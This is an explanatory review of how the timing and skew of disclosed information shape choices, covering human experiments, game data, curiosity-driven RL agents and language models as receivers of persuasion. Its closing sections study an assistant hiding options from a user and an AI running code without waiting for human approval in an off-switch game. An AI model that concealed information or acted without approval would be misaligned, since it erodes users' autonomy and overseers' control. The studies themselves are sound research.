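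A *positively skewed* clue is conclusive when it is good news. If 50 of 100 participants are winners, it might tell 25 of them that they have won, which lowers the other 75 participants' chance of having won to 1/3. A *negatively skewed* clue might instead tell 25 losers that they have lost, which raises everyone else's chance to 2/3. The instructions stated these probabilities, so mistakes in updating are unlikely to explain the choices.

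Of the participants who chose between these two clues, 79 percent took the positively skewed one. With weaker pairs of clues, the shares were 67 and 74 percent. In a second experiment with 250 people, they ranged from 67 to 81 percent. Other groups chose between one clue and no clue:

| Clue | Chance of winning after good news / bad news | Chose it over no clue | Average value over no clue |
|---|---|---|---|
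| Whole truth | 1 / 0 | 70% | 7.6 cents |
| Positively skewed | 1 / 0.33 | 87% | 24.2 cents |
| Balanced | 0.79 / 0.21 | 81% | 16.3 cents |
| Negatively skewed | 0.67 / 0 | 72% | 11.3 cents |

Participants valued the positively skewed clue about three times as much as the whole truth, even though the truth includes all the information in the clue. Thirty percent preferred hearing nothing to hearing the whole truth, while 13 percent preferred hearing nothing to hearing the clue. In the second experiment, 54 people who had refused the whole truth chose between a positively skewed clue and a balanced one. More than half took the positively skewed clue, although it was more informative.

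Masatlioglu and colleagues also ran two field studies with 1,226 people, one on genetic tests for Alzheimer's risk and one on feedback from an IQ test, and again found a preference for positive skew. Across their five studies, 11 to 30 percent of people avoided the most informative option. The University of Michigan's *OK, doc—just give it to me…skewed?* presents positively skewed tests as a "foot-in-the-door" for patients who would otherwise refuse to know.

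In *A Computational Reproduction of "Intrinsic Information Preferences and Skewness"*, Gauriot, Liu and colleagues reran the analysis and confirmed the conclusions with other statistical tests. This rules out many calculation errors but adds no new participants. Diecidue and colleagues collected new choices and found that participants preferred positive skew when choosing what to learn about an outcome, but not when choosing between lotteries drawn in stages.

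### Why no simple model fits both results

These results are hard to reconcile with the box experiment. A positively skewed clue gives losers their bad news in pieces, while the gradual route that students liked when there was one prize gives winners their good news in pieces. A receiver with square-root news utility would choose the negatively skewed clue, however much weight they put on losses.

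A Kreps–Porteus agent with φ(x) = 0.5 + 4(x − 0.5)³ has the opposite problem. It chooses as the majority did here, because its average value of φ is 0.61 with the positively skewed clue, 0.5 with the whole truth and 0.39 with the negatively skewed clue. But it is indifferent in both problems where the boxes open one at a time.

The student with v(x) = x^1.1 would also choose the wrong clue. Peak-trough utility can fit both experiments with other values, for instance if she also enjoys comebacks (θₗ is negative) and v is steep only when she is nearly certain to win.

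Gul and colleagues suggest that earlier experiments got different results from theirs partly because those experiments always started from even odds. Starting odds can't explain all of the difference, since Masatlioglu and colleagues found a preference for positive skew at other odds too. The two teams also asked different questions. Gul and colleagues compared each gradual route with an immediate answer, and never asked students to choose between good news in pieces and bad news in pieces. Their students also waited a minute between boxes, while Masatlioglu and colleagues' participants waited half an hour with a partial answer.

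A sender who fitted square-root news utility to the box choices would therefore offer a clue that about three quarters of participants in the other study rejected.

### What people give up for a schedule

Both teams asked participants whether payments of 1 to 50 cents would persuade them to accept the schedule they hadn't chosen. In each box problem, between 16 and 25 percent of students would switch for 1 cent. About a third refused even 50 cents, which was 5 percent of the prize.

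In the clue experiment, participants needed an average of 20.5 cents to give up a positively skewed clue for a negatively skewed one. That amount, about 2 percent of the prize, is a direct estimate of the largest payoff gap a sender could close by choosing between those two clues. The receiver who wants early answers, one of those used earlier to calculate the limit, would give up 21 percent, about ten times as much. Because the offers stopped at 50 cents, the average doesn't fully reflect some participants' stronger preferences.

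Participants valued a ticket worth $5 on average 7.6 cents (1.5 percent) more when they learned the full result immediately than when they got no early information. In the finance models that Epstein and colleagues examined, the premium for early resolution was often more than 20 percent of lifetime consumption. The experiment doesn't refute those models, because a half-hour wait for $10 is a poor test of a preference about a lifetime, but it does show that people who want an early answer may want it only a little.

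### Suspense in a card game

Li, Bramley and Gureckis (2021), in *Expectations about future learning influence moment-to-moment feelings of suspense*, tested Ely and colleagues' definition of suspense with games based on blackjack, in which players draw cards and lose if their total goes over a limit. In an earlier conference version, *The critical moment is coming*, participants saw identical sequences of cards but understood the rules differently. A player whose next card could end the game should feel suspense, while a player with the same hand should feel none if, under the rules as she understands them, no card can make her lose.

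Participants' reports of suspense followed the model. Definitions of suspense based only on the player's current uncertainty matched the reports less well than the expected movement in her beliefs did. The 2021 study also compared the model with rules of thumb from research on stories. Most of those rules couldn't account for how suspense rose and fell across the games.

These results support the formula as a description of what people feel, but they don't show whether people will give anything up for that feeling. On that question, Li and colleagues only propose a way to test whether more suspense makes people play more.

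### What keeps people watching

Sports audiences show how people behave, because viewers can change channel at any time. Researchers estimate each side's chance of winning from minute to minute, calculate suspense and surprise, and compare them with audience size. *Beliefs That Entertain* (Gandhi, Giuliano and colleagues, 2024) summarises five such studies.

| Sport | Sample | Response of viewers |
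|---|---|---|
| Men's tennis | 80 matches | Both matter, surprise two to five times as much as suspense |
| British football | 540 matches | Both matter, suspense much more than surprise |
| American professional basketball | 477 games | Both matter |
| Counter-Strike, a team shooting game | 104 professional games on Twitch | Suspense matters, surprise matters little |
| Japanese baseball | 877 games, 41 of them with eye-tracking data | Suspense holds attention more than surprise does |

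All five studies found an effect of suspense, and only the tennis study found a larger effect of surprise. The results may differ between sports because of how often the odds move, as in Ely and colleagues' comparison of football with basketball. Tennis is closer to basketball, since every point brings new information. The effects of suspense and surprise were stronger in the second half of tennis matches, but the football researchers saw no meaningful difference between halves.

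The factors that hold a viewer's attention also depend on what is on the screen. In the baseball study, viewers paid more attention to adverts after surprising moments than after suspenseful ones.

Audience figures measure how many people are watching at a given moment, which may be a poor guide to how much they enjoy the match. Gandhi and colleagues give the example of a referee who ignores a blatant foul. The shock might keep people watching, but they would probably abandon the sport if referees routinely ignored the rules.

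### 2.8 million video-game matches

Gandhi and colleagues instead studied whether players chose to play another match after finishing one. They used data from League of Legends, an online game in which two teams of five try to destroy each other's base. Riot Games, which makes the game and employed two of the seven authors, supplied records of nearly 2.9 million matches played on its North American server between March and August 2018. The matches lasted about 31 minutes on average.

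Gandhi and colleagues estimated players' beliefs with a machine-learning model rather than asking the players. They trained it to predict the winner at each minute of play from 133 variables, such as the gold and experience each player had collected. Its predictions stand in for the beliefs of an experienced player with accurate expectations, so an overconfident player's beliefs would differ from them.

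After winning, 59.6 percent of players started another match within an hour, compared with 58.8 percent after losing. This gap of 0.88 percentage points is small because playing again depends mostly on who people are and how much time they have. The difference between weekends and weekdays, for example, was 2.12 points. Gandhi and colleagues use the winner–loser gap as their unit. The table shows how the chance of playing again changes when a feature of the match rises by one standard deviation, a typical amount of variation between matches.

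| Feature of the match | Effect on losers | Effect on winners |
|---|---|---|
| Average chance of winning during the match | −1.5 gaps | −1.0 gap |
| Average suspense | +0.48 | +0.21 |
| Average surprise | −0.18 | −0.39 |

How well the player seemed to be doing had the largest effect on whether they played again. Losers whose chance of winning had averaged 44 percent were 1.3 percentage points less likely to play again than those whose chance had averaged 30 percent. Winners were also more likely to play again if they had been behind. Anticipatory pleasure would predict the opposite, since players should enjoy thinking that they will win. Gandhi and colleagues conclude that players compare the result with what they expected, so they mind a loss more if they had been ahead and enjoy a win more if they had been behind.

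The effect per unit of winning chance is about 1.5 times as large for losers as for winners. If players got no pleasure from expecting to win, this ratio would be the weight they put on losses. Gandhi and colleagues consider it consistent with the usual, somewhat higher estimate of about two.

Players liked suspense but disliked surprise, unlike the tennis audience. Losers played more when the surprises came in a few large pieces, and winners played more when they came in many small ones. Duraj and He's theory predicts this pattern, because most surprises are good news for winners and bad news for losers. Gandhi and colleagues suggest that diminishing sensitivity may explain the winners' preference.

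They also tested the psychological theory of *flow*, which holds that people become absorbed in tasks that are neither too easy nor too hard. Winners were most likely to play again when they had started with a 57 percent chance of winning, which fits the theory. Losers simply preferred better starting odds.

None of these estimates comes from an experiment, and Gandhi and colleagues had no identifiers for following a player from match to match. They could control for skill and recent play, but they couldn't measure every way in which players who often come from behind may differ from others. It is also hard to separate suspense from surprise, because their averages are highly correlated across matches (0.87).

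### A better game, according to the model

Gandhi and colleagues then asked how the game should release information to make people play more. They summarised the existing game as a table that gives, for each minute and each range of winning chances, the probability of moving to every other range in the next minute. A search procedure made many small changes to this table, widening the spread of possible movements in some places and narrowing it in others, and kept the changes that increased predicted play. The expected winning chance in the next minute still had to equal the current one, and the average match length had to stay about the same.

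The best version reveals more in the first five minutes and less afterwards. It raises the winner's average chance of winning during the match from 70 to 83 percent and lowers the loser's from 30 to 17 percent. This adds about 1.25 percentage points to losers' predicted chance of playing again and takes about 0.86 points from winners'. With smaller effects from suspense, surprise and starting odds included, losers gain 1.70 points and winners lose 0.95. The average across winners and losers rises by 0.38 points, which is 43 percent of the winner–loser gap.

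A more flexible model, which learned from the data which features of a match matter, produced another design with a predicted gain of 0.91 points, or 103 percent of the gap. Winners and losers both played more under this design. Gandhi and colleagues advise caution because adding more features changed the results and could worsen predictions for matches the model hadn't seen.

Both figures are predictions, and nobody has tried either design on real players. Riot has not changed the game because of this research. Its head of design told Gandhi and colleagues that the company had already made the early game more eventful after 2018 because designers felt it was too quiet. His account fits what the model implies, but he didn't say whether players then played more.

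The gain is also small in absolute terms. An increase of 0.38 percentage points would raise the share who play again from 59.2 to about 59.6 percent. Gandhi and colleagues estimate that, for a game this popular, the increase would add 5.9 million hours of play a month and, if revenue rises in proportion to play, $11 million of revenue a year.

The main assumption behind the predictions is that players would judge each match as they do now even if the mix of matches changed. Players may like a quick victory partly because it is rare, and would then like it less once it became common. They might also play differently, since a team that expects by the fifth minute to lose may stop trying. A trial that gave some players the new version and others the old one would show whether the predictions hold.

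### Small prizes and senders with nothing to gain

Most of this evidence concerns $10 prizes, waits of half an hour or less, and entertainment. The participants were often students, and about 82 percent of League of Legends players are male. Preferences may differ when the news is serious. Gul and colleagues cite research on testing for Huntington's disease, which is inherited and fatal, as a case where people clearly prefer to find out late. Of the studies here, the field study of Alzheimer's risk comes closest to such a decision, and some of its participants also avoided the most informative test.

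Hardly any of the evidence involves a sender whose interests conflict with the receiver's. In the laboratory, participants chose a schedule, and a computer carried it out with stated probabilities. Participants gave up cents to get the schedules they preferred, which shows that schedules can outweigh small differences in payoff, but nobody designed those schedules to get money out of them. Participants who suspected such a motive might ask for a different schedule or ignore the clues.

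A games company has its own interests, because it earns money from purchases people make while playing. Gandhi and colleagues treat extra play as a sign that players enjoy the game more, though they acknowledge that the connection isn't certain. Acland's study, which they include in their survey of earlier research, gives a reason for doubt. It looked at an online word game that let players limit their own playing time. Skilled players who sought out hard challenges were the most likely to use the limit, and so to want help stopping, even though the theory of flow expects these players to be the most absorbed.

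## AI systems whose observations someone else controls

Developers and operators choose most of what an AI system observes, and usually the order too, so they have a sender's powers. Whether a disclosure schedule can sway the system depends on how its developers built it. Some agents get reward directly from how well or badly they predict, so they have belief-based utility by design. Others maximise a measure that gives extra weight to bad outcomes, and the exact formula determines whether they care about timing. Only experiments can show whether language models care about disclosure schedules.

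### Agents rewarded for being surprised

A reinforcement-learning agent tries actions, receives rewards and learns a rule for acting, called a *policy*, that maximizes its expected total reward. Learning is slow when rewards are rare, as in a maze where only the exit gives one, so developers often add an *intrinsic reward*, which the agent computes for itself. In *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, Hou, An and Du (2025) write the combined reward as r = rᵉ + βrⁱ, where rᵉ comes from the task, rⁱ is the intrinsic reward and β is its weight.

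A common intrinsic reward is prediction error. The agent has a *dynamics model*, a neural network that predicts the next observation from the current one and the chosen action. After acting, the agent gets the squared difference between the predicted and actual observations as its reward, then trains the model on the new observation. Familiar places soon give almost no reward, so the agent moves on to places it can't yet predict.

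This agent resembles the viewer who enjoys surprise, but the viewer cares about changes in her probability of the result, while the agent's reward depends on how badly it predicted the message itself. Suppose news about the even-chance ticket arrives as messages of 0 or 1, and the agent already knows all the probabilities. If a message is 1 with probability p, the agent's best prediction is p, and its average squared error is p(1 − p).

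| Messages | Reward in period 1 | Reward in period 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Result at once | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Hint that leads to 0.25 or 0.75, then the result | 0.25 | 0.1875 | 0.4375 |
| Coin toss unrelated to the ticket, then the result | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

The coin toss adds nothing to the viewer's surprise, but it gives the agent the highest reward of the three. If β is 0.1, the toss adds 0.025 to the value of the ticket, which exactly makes up the difference in expected payoff between a prize of 1 and a prize of 1.05. Ten tosses would make up the difference between 1 and 1.5. An agent rewarded for accurate predictions has the opposite preference, and would get the most reward by finding a blank screen and staying in front of it.

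### The noisy television

If the maze contains a television showing static, the dynamics model never learns to predict the static. Every frame then gives the agent as much reward as the last, and the agent may stop exploring. Researchers call this the *noisy-TV problem*, and Hou and colleagues trace it to 2018 work by Burda and colleagues. The television may already be on, or the agent may turn it on by pressing a button.

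Suppose each frame gives a reward of 0.025, as each coin toss did, and the agent's discount factor is 0.99, so a reward one step later counts for 1 percent less. Watching forever is then worth 2.5, and the agent will ignore any task that ends the episode and gives a reward below 2.5. With a discount factor of 0.999, watching forever is worth 25.

The largest payoff gap that schedules can close for a suspense-lover depends on how uncertain she is about the prize, because the sender can resolve only that uncertainty. Here each frame brings new uncertainty, so the largest gap that schedules can close grows without limit as the agent becomes more patient. The sender doesn't need to know anything the agent wants to find out.

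The agent goes wrong because prediction error combines two kinds of uncertainty. Learning can reduce *epistemic* uncertainty, which comes from the agent's ignorance, but not *aleatoric* uncertainty, which comes from randomness in the world. Some older remedies try to estimate the aleatoric part and subtract it. Hou and colleagues tested one of these on images of handwritten digits, where one kind of transition was predictable and the other random. The reward it produced fell to zero for both kinds, but only after about 400 steps. Until then, the two rewards differed enough to draw an agent to the random transitions.

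### Rewarding progress instead of error

Hou and colleagues reward *learning progress* instead. A second network, the error model, predicts how large the dynamics model's error was before its latest update. The reward is the logarithm of this predicted error minus the logarithm of the current error. If an update halves the error on some observation, the reward is ln 2, or 0.69. If the agent is watching static, updates barely change the error, so the average reward is about zero.

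Under certain conditions, including that the noise in the observations is independent and normally distributed, this reward is provably zero exactly when the model has learned nothing from the data. In the test with handwritten digits, the rewards for predictable and random transitions both reached zero after about 150 steps.

In another test, the agent drives a car in a hilly landscape, and Hou and colleagues measured what share of the possible positions and speeds it visited. In the noisy version, one action freezes the car and replaces the observation with random numbers.

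| What the agent gets reward for | Share visited without noise | Share visited with noise |
|---|---|---|
| Learning progress | 76.5% | 67.0% |
| Disagreement among several models | 91.2% | 61.0% |
| Distance from remembered observations | 82.2% | 53.5% |
| Error in predicting a random network's output | 45.5% | 28.0% |
| Prediction error on features the agent controls | 90.9% | 12.8% |

The last agent explored almost everything until a television was added, then hardly anything. Learning progress held up best, though its lead over disagreement among models is uncertain because there were only five runs and its results varied by about 15 points. Without noise, three of its rivals explored more than it did.

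Blad, Längkvist and Loutfi (2026), in *Gradient-Momentum Coupling*, argue that a model's error is a poor measure of what it is learning. Training sometimes stalls for a long time and then improves abruptly. An agent rewarded for falling error would get no reward during the stall, and might leave just before the improvement. They instead measure how strongly each observation pushes the model's parameters in the directions they have recently been moving. Noise pushes in a different direction each time, so its effects cancel out.

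They tested this reward on four tasks in which between 0 and 75 percent of the labels were pure noise. An agent rewarded for prediction error chose the noisiest task most often, while an agent given the new reward split its attention almost equally among all four. The new reward therefore stops the agent from seeking out noise but doesn't make it avoid noise.

A sender who can only show static has little hold over an agent rewarded for progress, but one who can show it learnable patterns can still influence it. Suppose the agent's error on a pattern falls from 0.4 to 0.1. The agent gets a reward of ln 4, or 1.39, if this happens in one update, and 0.69 twice if the error passes through 0.2 on the way. The total is the same however the learning is divided, so each pattern yields a fixed amount of reward, much as a ticket has a fixed amount of variance. But the sender can introduce a new pattern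 whenever the agent has mastered the last one. A program that generated learnable puzzles without end could hold this agent's attention as the television held the other agent's. Hou and colleagues used only noise as the distraction, so their experiments don't show how strong this effect would be.

The agent also computes these rewards only during training. Its policy is usually fixed afterwards, so a television can keep it watching only if it had learned to watch by then.

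### Agents that allow for risk at every step

An ordinary reinforcement-learning agent maximises its average total reward, so a hint it can't use doesn't change its choices. Some developers train agents on a *risk-sensitive* objective to make them more cautious. *Markov Decision Processes with Risk-Sensitive Criteria* (2023) surveys these objectives.

The agent is also meant to carry out its plans, and *Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning via Dynamic Time-Consistent Risk Measures* (2023) builds this requirement into the risk measure. One way to ensure this is to apply the risk measure at every step to the value of what follows. The timing of observations then matters because it determines which risks the agent evaluates together.

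Suppose the agent values a prospect by its CVaR over the worst 75 percent of outcomes and recalculates it after every message. If a single announcement reveals the result of the even-chance ticket, the ticket is worth 0.333 beforehand, because the worst 75 percent consists of 50 points of losses and 25 of wins. If a hint first moves the chance of winning to 0.25 or 0.75, the ticket is worth 0 after a discouraging hint, because the worst 75 percent is all losses, and 0.667 after an encouraging one. Before the hint, the worst 75 percent is then 50 points at 0 and 25 at 0.667, so the ticket is worth 0.222.

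| Schedule | Value of the ticket |
|---|---|
| Good news in pieces (a win ruled out, or raised to 0.75) | 0.370 |
| Single announcement, early or late | 0.333 |
| Balanced hint (0.25 or 0.75), then the result | 0.222 |
| Bad news in pieces (a win confirmed, or lowered to 0.25) | 0.111 |

If the alternative is a sure 0.35, the agent takes the ticket only when the good news comes in pieces. If the alternative is a sure 0.3, a balanced hint makes the agent refuse a ticket it would otherwise take. An operator can therefore change the agent's choice by adding an observation that the agent has no use for. The unrelated coin toss has no effect on this agent because it doesn't change the agent's chance of winning.

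If the agent applied the measure only once, to its total reward, it would value the ticket at 0.333 under every schedule. But it might then make plans it later wanted to change.

Another common objective, which *A Theory of Choice Bracketing under Risk* (2021) treats as a generalisation of Kreps–Porteus preferences, replaces the average with an exponential formula that penalises variation. *Did Harold Zuercher Have Time-Separable Preferences?* (2024) gives a condition under which recursive agents prefer early resolution. With the exponential formula, the condition holds whenever the agent discounts the future. Suppose the risk-aversion parameter is 2, the discount factor is 0.9 and any prize arrives after two periods. The even-chance ticket is worth 0.243 if the agent learns the result after one period and 0.229 if it learns only when the prize arrives. A sure 0.29 on the same date is worth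 0.235, so the agent chooses the ticket if the news comes early and the sure prize if it comes late. When the news is early, the agent discounts the prize before allowing for risk, which makes the risk look smaller.

An agent's own actions can determine when it learns something. In the Zuercher paper, a manager decides when to replace engines, and keeping an old engine means that uncertainty about its failure resolves later. A maintenance agent with a recursive objective might therefore replace a component partly to end the uncertainty.

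*Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) covers neural networks that solve economic models with Epstein–Zin preferences, including models of climate policy. These preferences belong to the imaginary planner whose problem the network solves. The solution may show that the planner would give up a lot for early news, but this isn't evidence that the network has preferences of its own.

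### What the operator of a language model controls

A language model responds to its *context*, the text it receives as input. This usually includes instructions, the conversation so far, documents and the results of tools such as web searches. An operator can edit or withhold nearly all of this and choose the order it arrives in. Developers also choose the order of examples and feedback in training, which changes the model itself.

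A model computes only while it is processing or producing text, so waiting a day differs from waiting a second only if something in its context shows the time. The timing of a disclosure therefore matters to the model mostly because it determines what the model has read before it must choose.

Controlling what an agent learns can matter a great deal even if the agent has no preference about when uncertainty resolves. *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (2026) had models handle customer complaints. Some had to learn what had happened by talking to the customer, while others got the whole story at the start. The fully informed agents treated customers more fairly on all three of the study's measures and spent somewhat more on goodwill offers. The others tended to make their first offer after learning only about a fifth to a quarter of the relevant information. A customer who reveals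 things slowly may get a worse offer, but only because the agent knows less when it decides.

There appears to be no published test of whether language models prefer to learn an outcome early, late or in pieces when they can't use the information. Models can describe such preferences and explain the theory behind them, but that doesn't show they have any. Tests of patience instead measure willingness to wait for a larger payment. *EconEvals* (2025), for example, asks models to choose for a user between $100 now and a larger sum after a month, six months, a year or five years. A test of when models prefer to learn an outcome would keep the payment date fixed and change only the date of the news.

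A test of whether models care when uncertainty resolves would also have to rule out imitation, since models have read many accounts of what people choose. In *Mimicry without understanding* (2026), models read what most people supposedly did in an experiment with either 43 or 10,583 participants, then accept or reject a set of coin-toss lotteries. Researchers could similarly tell models that most people prefer to get news late and see whether the models' choices change.

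An operator gains no new power by instructing a model to dislike waiting. The model might then choose the ticket with the early answer, but the operator could have told it which ticket to take.

### Whether language models look for information they can use

The closest evidence concerns helpful information. In *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?*, Tafveez (2026) asked four models from OpenAI and Anthropic whether to deploy a system immediately or inspect safety evidence first. A successful deployment was worth 100 points, a failure −150 and a cancellation 0. The 900 scenarios varied the probability and severity of a problem, the penalty for inspecting and how the prompt presented the evidence.

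Claude Opus 4.8 inspected in 96 percent of runs, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 72 percent, GPT-5.5 in 68 percent and o3 in 48 percent. If every problem caused a failure, inspecting would save 150 points whenever there was a problem, so it would be worth 15 points on average when the probability of a problem was 10 percent and 105 points when it was 70 percent. Yet raising the probability from 10 to 70 percent increased the inspection rate by at most 21 percentage points in any model, even though the models nearly always explained their choices in terms of expected value. Severity had a much larger effect.

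Tafveez then tested whether models avoid knowledge that would create a duty to act, as people sometimes do. In a separate set of 50 scenarios, all four models always inspected when inspection was free and created no duty. Charging 60 points lowered the rate to 72 percent for Opus, 33 for GPT-5.5, 32 for Sonnet and 18 for o3. When inspection was free, adding a duty to fix any problem had little effect unless the prompt also mentioned that the project might be delayed or cancelled. With that threat, o3 inspected 40 percent of the time, compared with 86 percent without it. The models were mostly avoiding the charge or the threat to their payoff, not the information itself. An operator can therefore keep a model ignorant by penalizing it for gathering evidence, but this doesn't show that the model would rather not know.

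Models can also have information and fail to use it. *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore* (2026) planted solutions to tasks in the environments of language-model agents. The agents regularly found the solutions but didn't use them. If a model ignores a message, the sender can't influence the model by changing when the message arrives.

### Language models as receivers of persuasion

Several studies have put language models in the judge's position. In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, Cheng and You (2025) had one model argue for a claim while another rated its agreement from 1 to 7. They used 475 cases from collections of human debates and compared one round of argument with three. The table shows how far DeepSeek-R1, the strongest sender, moved three small receivers towards its claim.

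| Receiver | Change after one round | Change after three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.23 | 1.27 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.71 | 1.06 |
| Mistral-7B | 1.48 | 1.81 |

Three rounds were more persuasive with every receiver, but they also contained more argument. To isolate the effect of timing, an experimenter would have to give one group a single message with exactly the same content that the other group got in three.

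The average rise is puzzling because a calibrated Bayesian's average belief can't rise. Perhaps the ratings jump when beliefs cross certain thresholds, as the judge's verdict did, or perhaps the receivers don't fully account for the sender's wish to convince them.

Other results also suggest that models are imperfect Bayesians. *Information Bargaining* first tested five models on 62 persuasion settings with known theoretical solutions, and only o3 and DeepSeek-R1 came close enough to the theory to take part in the main experiment. In *Steering the Herd* (2025), one model chose how precise other models' private evidence would be. The receiving models reacted too little to evidence that agreed with their beliefs and too much to evidence that contradicted them. The order of evidence could affect such receivers, as it did the biased judges of Azrieli and Das, even if the receivers neither enjoyed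 nor disliked any schedule.

The design of some experiments excludes any preference about when uncertainty resolves. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) instructs its Bayesian receiver to update by Bayes' rule and always choose the action with the highest expected utility. A receiver that follows these instructions can't reveal any other preference.

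An operator can also influence a model through wording. In *Information Design with Large Language Models*, Dütting, Hossain and colleagues (2025) distinguish a signal, which depends on the state, from a *framing*, which does not depend on the state but still changes the receiver's prior. Their example is a clothing brand whose slogan affects what customers expect before they see any discount. An operator likewise controls both the instructions a model reads and the tool results that follow.

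Dütting and colleagues show that a small change in the prior can have a large effect if the signal is fixed. Suppose the prosecutor keeps the same investigation but the judge's prior is 0.29 instead of 0.3. The result *g* now leaves her slightly less than 50 percent sure of guilt, so she acquits everybody. If he can adjust the investigation to her new prior, he still wins a conviction in 58 percent of cases.

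### When an assistant limits what a person sees

The AI system can also be the sender. In an *assistance game*, a person and an AI assistant want the same outcome, but only the person knows exactly what she wants. In *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024) ask whether such an assistant would ever hide information from her.

In one of their examples, the user must pick a version of some software, and only the assistant knows which versions will work on her machine. Suppose one of four available versions works. If she sees all four, she has a one in four chance of picking the right one. If the assistant hides the other three, she always picks the right one, even if she doesn't know that it is hiding anything. If she knows the assistant's rule, the shortened list also tells her which version works, so she has gained information,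 although the list alone would suggest that she had lost some.

Emmons and colleagues prove that a person and her AI assistant can always do as well as possible with an assistant policy that, taken as a whole, doesn't leave her less informed. If the assistant can talk to her freely, it doesn't need to hide anything. Their proof assumes that talking takes no time or effort, which is rarely true.

Hiding information can help a person who makes mistakes. Suppose she chooses between two settings for a command. The worse one is worth 0, and the better one is worth 1 or 7 with equal probability. A full manual gives the exact values, while a short summary says only which setting is better. She is more likely to choose the worse setting when the difference looks small. Under a standard model of such errors, she gets 3.93 on average with the summary and 3.86 with the manual. Blackwell's guarantee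 fails here because she doesn't always take the best action, not because she dislikes knowing the values.

Limiting what the AI observes raises a different problem. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) study an AI that can act, wait for a person's approval or switch itself off. The AI shares the person's goals, but each may know something the other doesn't.

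In their example, the AI has code for deleting files and knows whether the code is old or modern, while the person knows whether her operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0. All four combinations are equally likely, and the payoffs from running the code are:

| Operating system | Old code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the AI always waits for her approval, she does best to approve only on version 2.0, which gives an average payoff of 1. The average rises to 1.75 if the AI runs old code without asking and waits only when the code is modern. The AI therefore sometimes acts without her approval even though its goals are the same as hers.

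If a developer hid the code type from the AI, the AI would do best to wait every time, and the average payoff would fall back to 1. But Garber and colleagues prove that in some games, an AI waits less often when it knows less, or when the person knows more.
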